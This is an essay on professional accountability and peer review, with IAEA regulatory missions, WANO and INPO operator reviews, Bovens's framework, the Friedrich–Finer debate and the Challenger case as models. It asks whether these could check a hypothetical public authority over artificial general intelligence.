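# Peer Review Missions and Expert Panels as Checks on an AGI Authority

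## What it means to answer to fellow experts

Public bodies normally answer to voters, ministers, courts and auditors, but some also answer to people who do the same kind of work elsewhere. Nuclear regulators host teams of foreign regulators, reactor operators inspect one another's plants, and governments ask committees of scientists to judge public programmes. Scholars of public administration call this professional accountability. It appeals most where the work is so technical that few outsiders can tell whether an agency is doing it well. A public authority over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, would be an extreme case. It would also face a distinct problem, because most people able to judge its work have ties to the companies that build such systems.

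Japan offers an ordinary example. In January 2016, a team from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) spent twelve days reviewing the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which Japan had set up in 2012 after the Fukushima Daiichi accident. The team consisted of 19 experts from 17 countries and five IAEA staff (IAEA, 2016). They met the regulator's staff, watched inspections and visited nuclear sites. They praised the NRA's independence and told the Japanese authorities to amend the law so that the NRA could inspect more effectively. Philippe Jamet, the French regulator who led the team, put it more bluntly: "inspectors should be allowed to go where they want" (Claims Journal, *More Room for Improvement in Japan Nuclear Safety*, 2016). By January 2020, when a follow-up team arrived, the NRA had the right to inspect without notice at any time (The Japan Times, 2020).

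Another team from the IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) visited Japan from 26 January to 6 February 2026. In March, the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna (2026) announced that Japan had already begun work on the team's recommendations. The written report did not reach Tokyo until 6 May, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026).

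Members of these teams could not give the NRA orders or change Japanese statutes. The new inspection powers followed the 2016 visit, but this does not prove that the visit caused them; the NRA may have wanted them anyway and welcomed the foreign support. Still, a sovereign state's regulator had explained itself to foreigners and treated their verdict as something it had to act on.

### Bovens's definition

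People use the word "accountability" for almost anything good about government. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), complained that it had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, wanted a definition narrow enough to settle whether a given agency is accountable to anyone at all. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the forum being whoever receives the explanation and judges it. The relationship has seven elements:

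1. There is an actor and there is a forum.
2. The actor has an obligation towards the forum.
3. The obligation is to explain and justify, which is more than supplying information.
4. What the actor explains is its own conduct.
5. The forum can ask questions.
6. The forum can pass judgement.
7. The actor may face consequences.

The 2016 mission to Tokyo clearly included explanation, questions and judgement. Obligation and consequences are harder to find, because these missions come at the host's request and the visitors can only make recommendations.

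Bovens is fairly lenient on both points. An obligation can be informal or even self-imposed, as when an organisation volunteers for an audit. Consequences can be as soft as bad publicity, and someone other than the forum may impose them. Ombudsmen and many audit offices, for example, expose waste but have no power to stop it, and leave it to parliament to press the minister. But Bovens insists that some consequence be possible. Without that, he argues, an organisation is only passing on information, not being held to account. Other scholars require only reporting, justification and debate. An IAEA mission easily meets their standard, but it meets Bovens's only if a bad report could have consequences for the host, at home or among its peers.

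The definition also excludes transparency alone and consultation, both of which are often mistaken for accountability. An agency can publish every document it owns even if no particular person has the job of reading them and objecting. Consultation gathers opinions before a decision, whereas accountability concerns what the actor has already done.

### Five forums, and the professional one among them

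Bovens sorts forums into at least five kinds: political (voters, their representatives, parties and the media), legal (courts), administrative (auditors, inspectors and ombudsmen), professional (peers) and social (interest groups, charities and clients). Each wants different information and judges by different criteria, so a public body that satisfies one may well disappoint another. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes.

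The regulators who visited Japan on the IAEA's 2026 mission found the NRA highly independent, according to the Japanese government. On the second day of their visit, the Japanese citizens' group CNIC published *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026), which describes a situation that "casts doubt on the independence of its regulatory behavior". The two verdicts don't necessarily contradict each other, because they rest on different standards. CNIC judged the NRA against what the Fukushima accident commission had demanded of a new regulator, including independence from the plant operators, while IAEA teams use the agency's own safety standards.

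A professional forum is a body of fellow experts to which an organisation explains its conduct and which judges it by the standards of the profession. Bovens was thinking more of individual professionals. Many public managers trained as engineers, doctors, teachers or police officers, and they remain subject to their professional associations. These associations write codes that bind every member, and supervisory bodies enforce the codes through peer review. After a medical error, a disciplinary tribunal tries to establish how far the individual physician's performance met the standard. The physician cannot shift responsibility to the hospital, and the tribunal does not hold the hospital's director responsible for everyone's conduct.

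### When the whole agency is in the dock

A visiting team of regulators assesses whether an organisation has adequate laws, staff, procedures and habits, rather than judging individuals. The two kinds of review differ in more than the number of people involved.

Treating an agency as a single actor makes some faults easier to find. A large organisation's conduct often results from what Bovens calls "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions", in which officials inherit rules from people who have left and pass half-finished plans to people who have not yet arrived. A tribunal looking for a culprit may find none, but a team reviewing the agency as a whole can say what is wrong with the system without finding one. In Japan, for example, the fault in the inspection rules lay in legislation that the NRA could not amend by itself, and no inspector had misbehaved. The 2016 team therefore addressed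 its advice to the government as well as to the regulator.

The drawback is that nobody in particular is bound by the verdict. The NRA's chairman at the time said that his agency would "seriously consider" the findings. This was a proper response, but it didn't commit anyone to acting on them.

The obligation to answer is also weaker among peers. Bovens treats a disciplinary committee as a case of vertical accountability, in which the forum has formal power over the actor. A doctor who ignores its summons can expect to be penalized. Accountability between bodies of equal standing is horizontal, and the actor gives an account because it chooses to or because refusing would look bad. In July 2025, 20 senior regulators from 17 countries, including Russia and the United States, reviewed China's nuclear regulator at the Chinese government's request (IAEA, 2025). China could have declined to be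 reviewed, and it could also decide whether to invite the team back for a follow-up.

Bovens describes an arrangement between these two, which he calls diagonal accountability. An audit office usually cannot command the agency it audits, but agencies pay attention to it because it reports to a parliament that can. Peer reviewers could work in the same way if their reports went to someone with power over the host. Whether a review is serious or merely courteous probably depends largely on who receives the report.

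### Answerability and controllability

An official is answerable if he must explain and justify his conduct to someone entitled to question and judge it. He is controllable if someone can give him orders, reverse his decisions or remove him. Writers on accountability often conflate the two. Bovens cites the example of the political scientist Arthur Lupia, who calls an agent accountable to a principal when the principal can control the agent. Bovens prefers to distinguish them because accountability is only one form of control. A budget cut or a direct order also steers an agency, but neither requires anyone to explain anything.

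Control and questioning can each exist without much of the other. A president who can dismiss an agency head at will has control over her even if he never asks her a question. Jamet's team could question the NRA for twelve days but had no control over it.

For most agencies the distinction makes little practical difference, since the minister who hears the explanation can also act on it. It matters a great deal when a legislature deliberately weakens control, as the US Congress has long done. Strauss (2021) describes how Congress increasingly placed multimember bodies, such as the Interstate Commerce Commission and the Federal Reserve Board, outside the executive structure that the president and cabinet dominate.

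An AGI authority would take this design further. It is a hypothetical public body that can build, license or halt the most capable AI systems, and whose leaders the executive cannot remove at will. This protection is meant to stop a president or prime minister from replacing the leaders overnight and turning the systems under their command to his own ends. But it also removes the most direct means of correcting the leaders themselves. Courts would remain, as would the legislature's power over statutes and money and any legal duties to respond that a founding law might impose. Keeping the leaders in check would therefore depend more on answerability than it does in an ordinary ministry.

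Whether fellow experts could fill that role depends on what one wants from them. *Does Public Accountability Work?* (Bovens, Schillemans and 't Hart, 2008) offers three standards for judging an accountability arrangement: whether it helps elected bodies monitor and steer the executive (democratic), whether it prevents or uncovers abuse of power (constitutional), and whether it makes government better at its job (learning). Peer review looks best on learning, since practitioners from elsewhere know what good work looks like and have often made the same mistakes. It serves democratic control only indirectly, by telling legislators things they could not have found out for themselves. It looks weakest on the constitutional standard, because uncovering abuse takes powers of investigation that visiting reviewers seldom have, and a team that has come to compare inspection procedures may not be looking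 for abuse.

That last weakness is the worrying one for an AGI authority. Bovens and colleagues quote the political scientist Jonathan Koppell's warning that some government-sponsored enterprises, which mix public tasks with private form, have the resources and position to "control their own controllers". An authority that held the most capable systems and employed many of the people who understood them could come to control its reviewers in the same way.

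### Friedrich against Finer

In the early 1940s, two political scientists disagreed about whether experts can hold officials responsible at all, and later writers still start from their dispute. It arose amid growing doubt that politicians make policy while officials merely carry it out. Overeem (2010), in *The politics-administration dichotomy*, traces this doubt to a 1933 essay by Luther Gulick, who pointed out that any official with discretion is bound to determine policy. For example, a law that tells an inspector to keep reactors "safe" leaves the inspector to decide how safe they must be.

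In *Public policy and the nature of administrative responsibility*, Carl Friedrich of Harvard (1940) argued that if officials make policy as they execute it, orders from above cannot guarantee responsible conduct, because they do not cover every decision. Parliaments lack the time and knowledge to follow technical work, and the fear of punishment teaches officials to avoid blame rather than do the job well. He opened with the Munich Pact of 1938, which his opponent took as an attempt to show that responsibility to Parliament does not work. Friedrich looked for standards that operate when no minister is watching. One was technical knowledge. An official who ignores what his field knows acts irresponsibly, and colleagues in that field can tell. Later writers call these colleagues the "fellowship of science". The other standard was popular sentiment, which short summaries tend to omit. GovLoop,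 a website for public servants, has Friedrich holding that professional standards and technical knowledge are enough, but his actual view, that officials answer partly to their peers, is more defensible.

Herman Finer, a British political scientist, replied in 1941, accepting most of Friedrich's facts but rejecting his conclusion. He argued that responsibility can mean either having to account to another person for something or feeling an inner sense of duty, and that Friedrich had substituted the second for the first. In Finer's view, an official who answers to his conscience and his colleagues ultimately decides for himself what he owes the public. He concluded that elected representatives should set the course of public servants in as much detail as is technically feasible, and should be able to punish departures from it. He thought history left no doubt that power without outside punishment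 leads to abuse sooner or later, including abuse by dedicated experts whose zeal leads them to do more than anyone asked. He also denied that control must reduce performance, calling administrative responsibility "a contributor to efficiency in the long run". His view resembles what Overeem, following later American writers, describes as overhead democracy, in which the popular will passes through elections to the top of government and then down the hierarchy, while accountability runs back up the hierarchy to elected leaders and, through them, to voters.

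The best reply Friedrich could make to Finer is that those who control an agency need someone to tell them what is going on. A legislature can dismiss an agency head after a disaster, but to act before one it has to know that the agency's technical assurances are wrong, and it will usually learn that from other experts. Without their scrutiny, it acts late and sometimes punishes the wrong person.

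Finer's best reply is that professional standards depend on political control. He expected officials' sense of duty to be about as strong as that control, and to decay where it is weak. He could add that peers are good judges of whether a method is sound but have no special standing to say what the public should want or how much risk it should bear. The fellowship of science is also unelected, and its members have their own careers and loyalties.

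Friedrich and Finer were partly arguing about different questions. Friedrich was mostly describing how to get competent decisions from people with discretion, while Finer was mostly describing who is entitled to the final say. A peer review mission can help with competence but has no claim to the final say. An AGI authority would be awkward for both men's views. Its legislature would understand little of the work, which is Friedrich's complaint. Its leaders would be hard to remove, which takes away the political backing that Finer thought professional standards needed. I expect Finer would call a panel of visiting experts useful advisers but deny that anyone was holding the authority responsible.

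The argument continues. Turner and Mazur (2025) observe that "output legitimacy", the idea that an institution earns its authority through results, has become a standard substitute for deliberative democracy, especially for bodies such as the European Union that popular movements can hardly reach. Finer would have asked who judges the results, though Friedrich would have seen the idea's appeal.

### What happened at NASA

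On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. The evening before, engineers at the contractor that built the booster rockets had advised against launching in the cold because they feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints would fail. Managers overruled them. A presidential inquiry, the Rogers Commission, looked for technical and managerial causes.

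Romzek and Dubnick (1987), in *Accountability in the Public Sector*, considered that focus too narrow. They argued that public agencies face conflicting expectations and manage them through four types of accountability: legal, political, bureaucratic and professional. In the 1960s NASA relied heavily on the professional type, with managers deferring to engineers. Later it turned towards political accountability, which meant keeping outside supporters content, and bureaucratic accountability, which meant working through rules and the chain of command. These demands were all legitimate, but Romzek and Dubnick argue that meeting them distracted NASA from the professional standards that had been its strength. In their view, the reforms after the Challenger accident pushed NASA further in the same direction and were as likely to make matters worse as better.

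If they are right, there is at least one serious exception to Finer's view that political control helps performance in the long run. The case also fits what Bovens and colleagues later called accountability overload, one sign of which is a large number of mutually contradictory criteria. An AGI authority that had to satisfy a legislature, courts, auditors and several expert panels at once could get worse at its work with each body added.

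But this is one agency and one accident, and Romzek and Dubnick chose it because it ended badly. The same arrangements had produced 24 shuttle flights without a lost crew. Nobody can tell how much of the failure the shift explains without a comparison, such as a similar agency that kept deferring to its engineers under the same political pressure. They claim only that the shift explains part of it.

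Jones, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, traces the same accident to the Apollo moon programme, the period that Romzek and Dubnick hold up as the professional one. *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* argues that estimates of the chance of another fatal accident were then so alarming that management ended risk analysis to avoid worrying the public. As a result, the shuttle's designers accepted an unmeasured risk that was too high. One could read this as political pressure starting earlier than Romzek and Dubnick thought, which would move their account back a decade without refuting it, but it does make the 1960s a less attractive model.

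The sociologist Diane Vaughan raises a difficulty for both Finer and Friedrich. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, she uses the launch decision to question whether the threat of punishment deters misconduct in organisations, since structure and culture shape what people inside consider acceptable. Staff who have come to see a damaged seal as normal do not think they are doing anything a superior would punish, and colleagues who have watched the same seals survive the same flights are unlikely to correct them.

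So the Challenger case supports the claim that legitimate political demands can crowd out technical judgement, even in an agency full of good engineers, but it does not show how often that happens. Because professional accountability at NASA meant deferring to the agency's own experts, the case also offers little evidence about whether outside engineers who did not share NASA's habits would have stopped the launch.

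## How IAEA missions review regulators and plants

In 2006 the IAEA merged several older services into the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS), through which nuclear regulators invite outsiders to review their work. The programme, which was behind the visits to Tokyo, had run 149 missions by the end of 2024, according to *IRRS home*, the IAEA's guide to the service. An IRRS mission is a peer review mission, in which practitioners from comparable organisations compare a host's work with agreed standards and report what should change. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS)* describes the service as "neither an inspection nor an audit" and as a way for regulators to learn from one another.

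### From the request to the follow-up

A government requests a mission by writing to the IAEA, usually two or three years before it wants the team to come. The agency may recommend a mission to a state and even send a draft proposal, but it has to wait for an invitation.

The two sides then agree on the scope. A full-scope mission covers ten modules, from the duties of government through licensing, inspection and enforcement to emergency preparedness. A state that wants to leave out an agency or a type of facility must give reasons, and then gets a limited-scope mission. The host and the team leader settle the terms of reference at a meeting six to nine months before the visit.

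By then the host should be well into its self-assessment, which usually takes more than nine months. Its staff answer long questionnaires based on the IAEA's safety requirements, attach evidence, note shortfalls and draft a plan to fix them. The reviewers receive all this two months before the mission, so the host largely decides what they see first. It may still disclose its faults. In the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Japan* (2016), the team noted that the NRA had already identified several of the problems the team listed.

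An IAEA coordinator picks the reviewers, typically 12 to 21, most of whom work for regulators in other countries. The coordinator consults the host to avoid conflicts of interest. At least half the reviewers should have taken part in a mission before, either as reviewers or as hosts.

The visit lasts nine to fifteen days. Reviewers read documents, interview staff and officials, and go out with inspectors to watch them work. In 2016 the team in Japan visited a power plant, a reprocessing plant and the Fukushima Daiichi site, and met with two power companies and several ministries. Reviewers can therefore check what the host has written about itself, but they depend on its cooperation throughout.

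Reviewers then sort their criticisms into two grades, recommendations and suggestions. A recommendation concerns something that directly affects safety and that an IAEA Safety Requirement covers. A suggestion concerns something the host could do better according to the agency's Safety Guides, which are only advisory. Reviewers can also record a good practice for other countries to copy. The report lists each finding under the paragraph of the standard that supports it. This protects the host from reviewers' personal preoccupations, but it also makes it hard for reviewers to criticise anything that no standard covers. The IAEA generally takes two to three years to produce a single standard, according to *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, by the Japanese government's Investigation Committee on the Fukushima accident. A team reviewing an AGI authority would have no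 comparable standards to cite until somebody wrote them.

The host sees a preliminary report before the team leaves and may correct its facts. It can do so again in the following weeks, though the findings do not usually change at that stage. The final version should follow within two months of those comments. The IAEA encourages states to publish the report, but the state decides. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority put the country's latest mission report online within a week of receiving it in May 2026.

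The IAEA advises states to host a follow-up mission two to four years after the first one, but the state has to invite this mission too. A smaller team then goes through the earlier findings and marks each as open or closed.

### Reviews of power plants

The IAEA runs a separate service for power plants, the Operational Safety Review Team (OSART), which examines the company that runs the reactors, not the regulator. Its reviewers cover nine fields, including training, maintenance, chemistry and emergency planning, and use their findings to judge the plant's safety culture. In the summer of 2015, a team spent two weeks at two reactors of the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO) Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in Japan. TEPCO had sent its invitation through the regulator. It has published the *Report of the Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) Mission* (2015) on its website, whereas operators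 keep their reviews of one another confidential.

Since hosts issue the invitations, they also choose the plants. Japan hosted five OSART missions between 1988 and 2009, and none went to Fukushima Daiichi. It is hard to blame the accident on the lack of a visit, because the nine fields mostly concern day-to-day plant operation, such as training and water chemistry, and a team might have said little about the height of a tsunami.

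### What a closed finding means

A full-scope IAEA mission to the UK in October 2019 made 24 recommendations and 19 suggestions. In 2024 a follow-up team of seven regulators from seven countries and three IAEA staff spent a week there. The team closed 19 of the recommendations and ten of the suggestions, and added four recommendations and two suggestions, according to World Nuclear News' *UK strengthens nuclear regulation, IAEA mission finds*. The main problem was that some of the regulatory bodies could not recruit or keep enough specialists and inspectors, which was affecting their work. The team recommended reforming pay where necessary.

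Belgium had its first visit of the current round in June 2023 and its follow-up in March 2026. The press release, reproduced in Energy Jobline's *IAEA Mission Recognizes Belgium's Continued Commitment to Strengthen Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2026), praises Belgium's "systematic" response and significant improvements. It also reports that Belgium had dealt with almost all of the suggestions but fewer than half of the recommendations.

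| Host | First mission | Follow-up | Recommendations closed | Suggestions closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 2016 | 2020 | 10 of 13 | 12 of 13 |
| United Kingdom | 2019 | 2024 | 19 of 24 | 10 of 19 |
| Belgium | 2023 | 2026 | 8 of 17 | 14 of 15 |

The IAEA rightly warns readers of its reports not to compare the number of findings between countries, because a wider scope will usually produce more of them. The table is more useful for comparing the kinds of findings each country left open. Most of the UK's open findings were advisory, while most of Belgium's concerned requirements. Adding the two grades together hides this difference, since the UK closed 67% of its findings and Belgium 69%.

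The IAEA (2023) noted that the Belgian regulator, FANC, needed secure funding and skills. FANC's *2026 CRR Belgium 10th CNS* (2026), available on its website, still lists the financing model as a challenge, because the regulator must find the resources it needs after reactors close. This assessment comes from a different group of peers, the countries that review one another under the Convention on Nuclear Safety.

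Between 2018 and 2022, IAEA follow-up teams reviewed 669 recommendations and suggestions and closed just under 85% of them, with individual countries ranging from 50% to 98%. According to the IAEA, the findings that stayed open mostly concerned matters such as passing nuclear laws, giving regulators enough money and staff, and setting national policy, many of which are for governments and parliaments to settle. Regulators seem to do much of what their foreign colleagues recommend when they can do it themselves, but to get stuck when it depends on people who did not take part in the review.

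The 85% also overstates how much hosts have finished, because reviewers can close a finding before the work is done if they expect it to be completed. In the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to Japan* (2020), the team closed a recommendation on the decommissioning of nuclear sites "on the basis of progress made and confidence in effective conclusion". The NRA was still working on the criteria for releasing a site, a central part of the recommendation, and expected to complete them later in the year. It also still did not formally confirm to operators of non-nuclear facilities that their responsibility had ended. The team may well have been right to trust a regulator that had made an effort.

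Closure rates also don't show whether a mission changed anything. A regulator that listed its own faults in the self-assessment might have corrected them without a mission. It can also schedule the follow-up for after it has made progress. A convincing study would compare regulators that hosted a mission early with similar ones that hosted theirs later, and would track something outsiders can measure, such as the number of unannounced inspections. The IAEA's figures have no such comparison group, so they are poor evidence that the findings caused the improvement, though they are decent evidence that hosts take findings seriously.

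### Who reviews whom

The July 2025 mission to China had a much bigger job, because the country had 59 reactors in operation, up from 32 at the previous mission in 2016, and another 32 under construction, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The team leader, Mark Foy, a former head of the UK's nuclear regulator, called the Chinese regulator "a strong, competent and trusted national regulator". The team also praised its use of AI tools in safety oversight. But the team's recommendations and suggestions included a documented process for developing inspection plans and a comprehensive programme for overseeing safety culture, which are fairly basic things for a regulator of 59 reactors to lack. China planned to publish the full report but promised only to consider a follow-up.

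In 2024 the IAEA underwent the same procedure at its director general's request. The agency uses radiation in its own laboratories, and the regulator who oversees that work is a member of its staff. Ten regulators from ten countries and two IAEA employees spent ten days on the review. The IAEA reported that they found a well-established system, but told the agency to review whether its regulator had enough people and money, and to consider formalising the arrangements that protect the regulator's independence. An AGI authority that both built and licensed AI systems would have the same problem with independence on a far larger scale. The agency deserves credit for requesting the review, but the advice on independence was politely worded and went to the organisation that employs the regulator.

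A small group of people leads these missions. Ramzi Jammal of the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission led all three of the follow-ups in the table. Carl-Magnus Larsson, who led the review of the IAEA, had been deputy leader in Japan in 2016 and 2020, and Foy had been a reviewer there in 2016. Leaders this experienced probably ask better questions and are less likely to accept evasive answers. But reviewers who know one another well, and whose own agencies will soon host missions, also have some reason to be lenient. They also share training and standards, so one mission after another could miss an error common to the whole profession.

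### Japan before and after Fukushima

Japan is the hardest test of IAEA review missions because it hosted one less than four years before the Fukushima Daiichi accident of March 2011.

Japan's nuclear regulator at the time was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), part of the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy, which promoted nuclear power. Both belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. The IAEA required regulators to be "effectively independent" of bodies that promote nuclear technology. In June 2007 ten regulators from nine countries, led by the head of the French regulator, André-Claude Lacoste, spent six days reviewing NISA's independence and much else. Their report, the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007), contains ten recommendations, 18 suggestions and 17 good practices.

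The team concluded that NISA was "effectively independent", reasoning that the law obliged the minister to put safety first whenever safety and promotion conflicted. It suggested only that future legislation could make this clearer. Its first recommendation was that Japan clarify the overlapping roles of NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate body that wrote safety guides and double-checked NISA's licensing work.

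The IAEA's 2007 review team asked Japan for clearer regulatory roles, but it treated independence as something NISA already had. After the accident, people remembered the review as a sterner warning than it was. *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (The Japan Times, 2011) said the IAEA had given Japan the same advice in 2007 as in 2011, which was to preserve regulatory independence and clarity of roles in all circumstances.

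Japan's parliamentary inquiry into the accident took a very different view, arguing that NISA had allowed some requirements to be voluntary and others to slip, Nuclear Engineering International reported. For example, NISA had wanted reports on earthquake resistance by 2009, but TEPCO decided internally to put off completing them until 2016. The inquiry also accused the power companies of lobbying, through their federation, to avoid or postpone measures that threatened to disrupt their plants. The government's own Investigation Committee was milder. It thought the Nuclear Safety Commission's checks had in practice secured NISA's independence, though it criticised the ministry for moving staff in and out of the agency every two or three years.

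The visitors missed what the parliamentary inquiry later found partly because they took a legal duty as evidence of how people behaved. They also had few chances to hear from critics. When planning the visit, the IAEA's team had insisted that reviewers needed "sufficient contact with reality" and had proposed meetings with local governments and non-governmental organisations. After the two sides agreed on a list, the team visited a power plant, several official bodies, an industry institute and the federation that the inquiry later accused of lobbying, but no local government or campaign group.

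The scope was also narrow, as Japan asked for a review of power plants only, without radiation protection. Unlike the missions to France, Germany, Russia and the United States, this one did not use the IAEA's requirements on emergency preparedness. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan later criticised the limited scope. It said the Swedish regulator had set a better example after an incident at the Barsebäck plant by inviting outsiders to review its work and following their advice.

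The 2007 team did identify some real problems. It recommended that inspectors have "unfettered access" to sites at any time, not only during the periods the law prescribed. It questioned the frequent rotation of staff. It also suggested, rather than recommended, that NISA do more about accidents worse than plants are designed to withstand, such as the one in 2011.

Japan did little in response. A few weeks after the visit, an earthquake struck the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, where the team had watched inspectors at work, and from then on NISA spent much of its time checking the seismic safety of reactors. In August 2009 NISA invited a follow-up mission for February 2010, but in November it asked the IAEA to postpone, and the IAEA agreed. Officials told the Investigation Committee that they had been too busy to prepare and that a domestic review of regulation was still under way. They also said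 it was generally understood that Japan should invite the team back only once it felt confident that it had answers. By March 2011 Japan had not sent another invitation.

The officials were overworked, and their reasons were not absurd. But they could postpone the follow-up review until they had done the work it would check, and nobody outside could hold them to the date. An earlier follow-up would probably not have prevented the accident, since none of the 2007 findings concerned tsunamis. But it would have recorded that inspectors still had no right to enter a plant whenever they wished.

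The next full review came in 2016, after Japan had abolished NISA and set up the NRA. The team called for inspectors to have free access to all facilities at any time, repeating the 2007 advice almost word for word. Claims Journal reported that Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator who assisted the team, said Japan had never acted on the earlier advice. Philippe Jamet, who led the 2016 mission, had also given the closing remarks at the 2007 mission, when he was a director at the IAEA.

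This time Japan changed the law. The IAEA gave the same advice as in 2007, but the regulator was new, the old one had been discredited, and the public had lived through a nuclear disaster. One country's history cannot show how much each of these changes mattered, but it suggests that foreign experts get results when someone in the host country already wants to act, and that a host with other priorities can ignore them for years with few consequences.

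### What is voluntary and what is not

In June 2011, after the Fukushima accident, the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, proposed that the agency send reviewers to power plants chosen at random, which would have taken away some of states' choice over hosting reviews. The action plan that member states adopted that September kept the reviews voluntary and only encouraged states to host them.

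The European Union requires its members to host an IRRS mission every ten years, under a nuclear safety directive amended in 2014. They must also host a similar mission on radioactive waste just as often. The EU has helped to pay for the programme. The reviewers' recommendations are still not binding, and formally even these missions take place at the host's request, as the one to Belgium did in 2026.

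A duty to host reviews also burdens regulators. The IAEA's *IRRS Workshop Highlights the Importance of Continuing to Enhance Regulatory Safety Oversight* reports on a meeting of regulators from 44 countries in October 2023, at which Mikulas Turner of the Slovak regulator called the double obligation a challenge for EU members. By then the IAEA had cut the number of self-assessment questions by 75%. Participants also wanted narrower missions for countries that had already been through two full rounds, with topics chosen by analysing known gaps. This would ease the load on small regulators, but it could miss problems that nobody had noticed yet. In 2007, if the parliamentary inquiry was right, neither NISA nor the visiting reviewers had noticed how little independence NISA had in practice.

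## How nuclear operators review each other

Power companies began reviewing one another's reactors before the IAEA sent teams to any. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and within the year US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to evaluate their plants. They had a lot of money at stake. Ellis (2015), in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, counts 237 reactors that US utilities ordered between 1965 and 1978, and 97 that they cancelled at a cost of billions. Ellis, a retired admiral who once ran INPO, attributes its founding to the shared crisis, the leadership of W. S. Lee of Duke Power, and an ultimatum that made membership compulsory in practice.

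The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) followed a worse accident, the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl. Operators in other countries realised afterwards that almost nobody outside the Soviet Union had been looking at Soviet plants. WANO's charter had 144 signatory companies in 1989, and every commercial nuclear operator in the world now belongs.

Ingemar Engkvist, then WANO's chief executive, explained the reasoning in World Nuclear News' *In Quotes*, an interview from around the end of 2022. He said that operators may compete to sell electricity, but they are "hostages of each other" because a serious accident anywhere hurts them all. When the Fukushima accident happened in 2011, he was working for a German-Swedish utility that was about to sign contracts to extend the lives of its German reactors, and the accident ended those plans overnight. *Hostages of Each Other* is also the title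 of political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 book on INPO. It describes how companies came to enforce standards on one another because any one of them could ruin the rest.

### What happens in a WANO review

Joining WANO is voluntary, but members must host its reviews. Before Fukushima, a plant could expect a review every six years. WANO then moved to one every four years, with a follow-up after two. It also reviews new reactors before they start. Peter Prozesky, a former head of WANO, said in EPRI Journal's *Advancing Safety in a Growing, Interconnected Fleet* (2017) that WANO requires operators to fix any shortcomings before they load fuel.

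Alexey Kovynev, a former shift supervisor at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, described the procedure in Nuclear Engineering International after joining his first review in 2013. The team leader must have reached the level of plant manager and worked in the industry for at least ten years. Up to 25 reviewers come from member companies, some of them abroad. Each has at least five years' experience and has held a job such as shift manager or head of department. About six months before the review, the plant sends them its procedures, performance figures, self-assessments and analyses of past mishaps.

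The team spends at least ten long working days on site. Reviewers usually work in pairs, with each pair covering a field such as maintenance or chemistry. The plant assigns them a counterpart who answers most of their questions. They read documents and interview staff but rely mainly on watching people work, including crews handling emergencies on a simulator. They compare what they see with WANO's performance objectives and criteria, which Kovynev likens to a description of an ideal nuclear station. This leaves them freer than IAEA reviewers to criticize mediocre performance at a plant that follows every rule.

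The team meets daily to pool its observations. When several observations show the same gap, the reviewers record it as an "area for improvement", with the facts, the possible consequences and the likely causes. Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen (2003), in *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process*, call this a bottom-up method because reviewers start with details and work out together why they matter. They add that reviewers carry their idea of good performance in their heads, which lets them assess a plant without prejudice but makes it hard to define what should count as an observation.

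Before leaving, the team checks the facts with the plant's managers and then presents the main problems to the company's chief executive in person. Staff at one of WANO's regional centres check the report for quality, and only the company and the regional centres receive it. Since Fukushima, the chief executive has also received a confidential score from 1 to 5, where 1 is the best. Two years after the review, a smaller team, often including some of the original reviewers, returns to see whether the plant has fixed the problems.

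Engkvist came to think that this was "not frequent enough" to show whether a plant's plans were working, so WANO has begun to monitor performance data more closely and to give members feedback roughly every quarter. INPO already does something similar. INPO executive Jeff Place told Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, that all the stations INPO covers now report the same data, which it uses to decide how closely to watch each one. Nearly 70% of the stations are in the category that needs the least attention.

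Closer monitoring still depends on what operators choose to report. WANO requires them to tell one another about mishaps, but Prozesky said in 2017 that it still occasionally found "silent" units, which reported none in a whole year. WANO investigates how these units report, evidently because it doubts that they had no mishaps.

### Why chief executives listen

WANO and INPO cannot order a reactor to close. In the United States, that power belongs to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Utilities pay for INPO and their chief executives sit on its board, which could make it lenient. However, the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes how the industry gave INPO ample authority to press individual members to change. INPO had only 27 members at the time of that report, so a chief executive with a badly run plant could not expect to go unnoticed.

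WANO tries to create the same pressure worldwide. In World Nuclear News' *WANO sees harmonisation as a key goal for nuclear operators*, Prozesky said chief executives had shared the industry's performance very openly at the association's closed general meeting in October 2017, which helped put pressure on those who needed to improve. But a month earlier he had told EPRI Journal that he would like to see chief executives discuss their scores with one another, which suggests that many did not.

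INPO's ratings also affect what utilities pay for insurance. One company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), underwrites essentially all the property insurance of US nuclear utilities, according to the ratings agency quoted in Captive International's *AM Best gives Nuclear Electric Insurance Excellent rating* (2019). A utility that dislikes NEIL's terms has few other insurers to choose from. Even a modest difference in premium would give directors a figure to ask about, whereas they might dismiss a poor rating alone as opinion.

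INPO's judgement has legal weight in one field, training. The NRC relies on INPO to accredit the training programmes that federal rules require. Every six years, a five-member panel decides whether to renew a programme's accreditation. At least three of the panel's members do not work for a nuclear utility, and the NRC checks the process annually.

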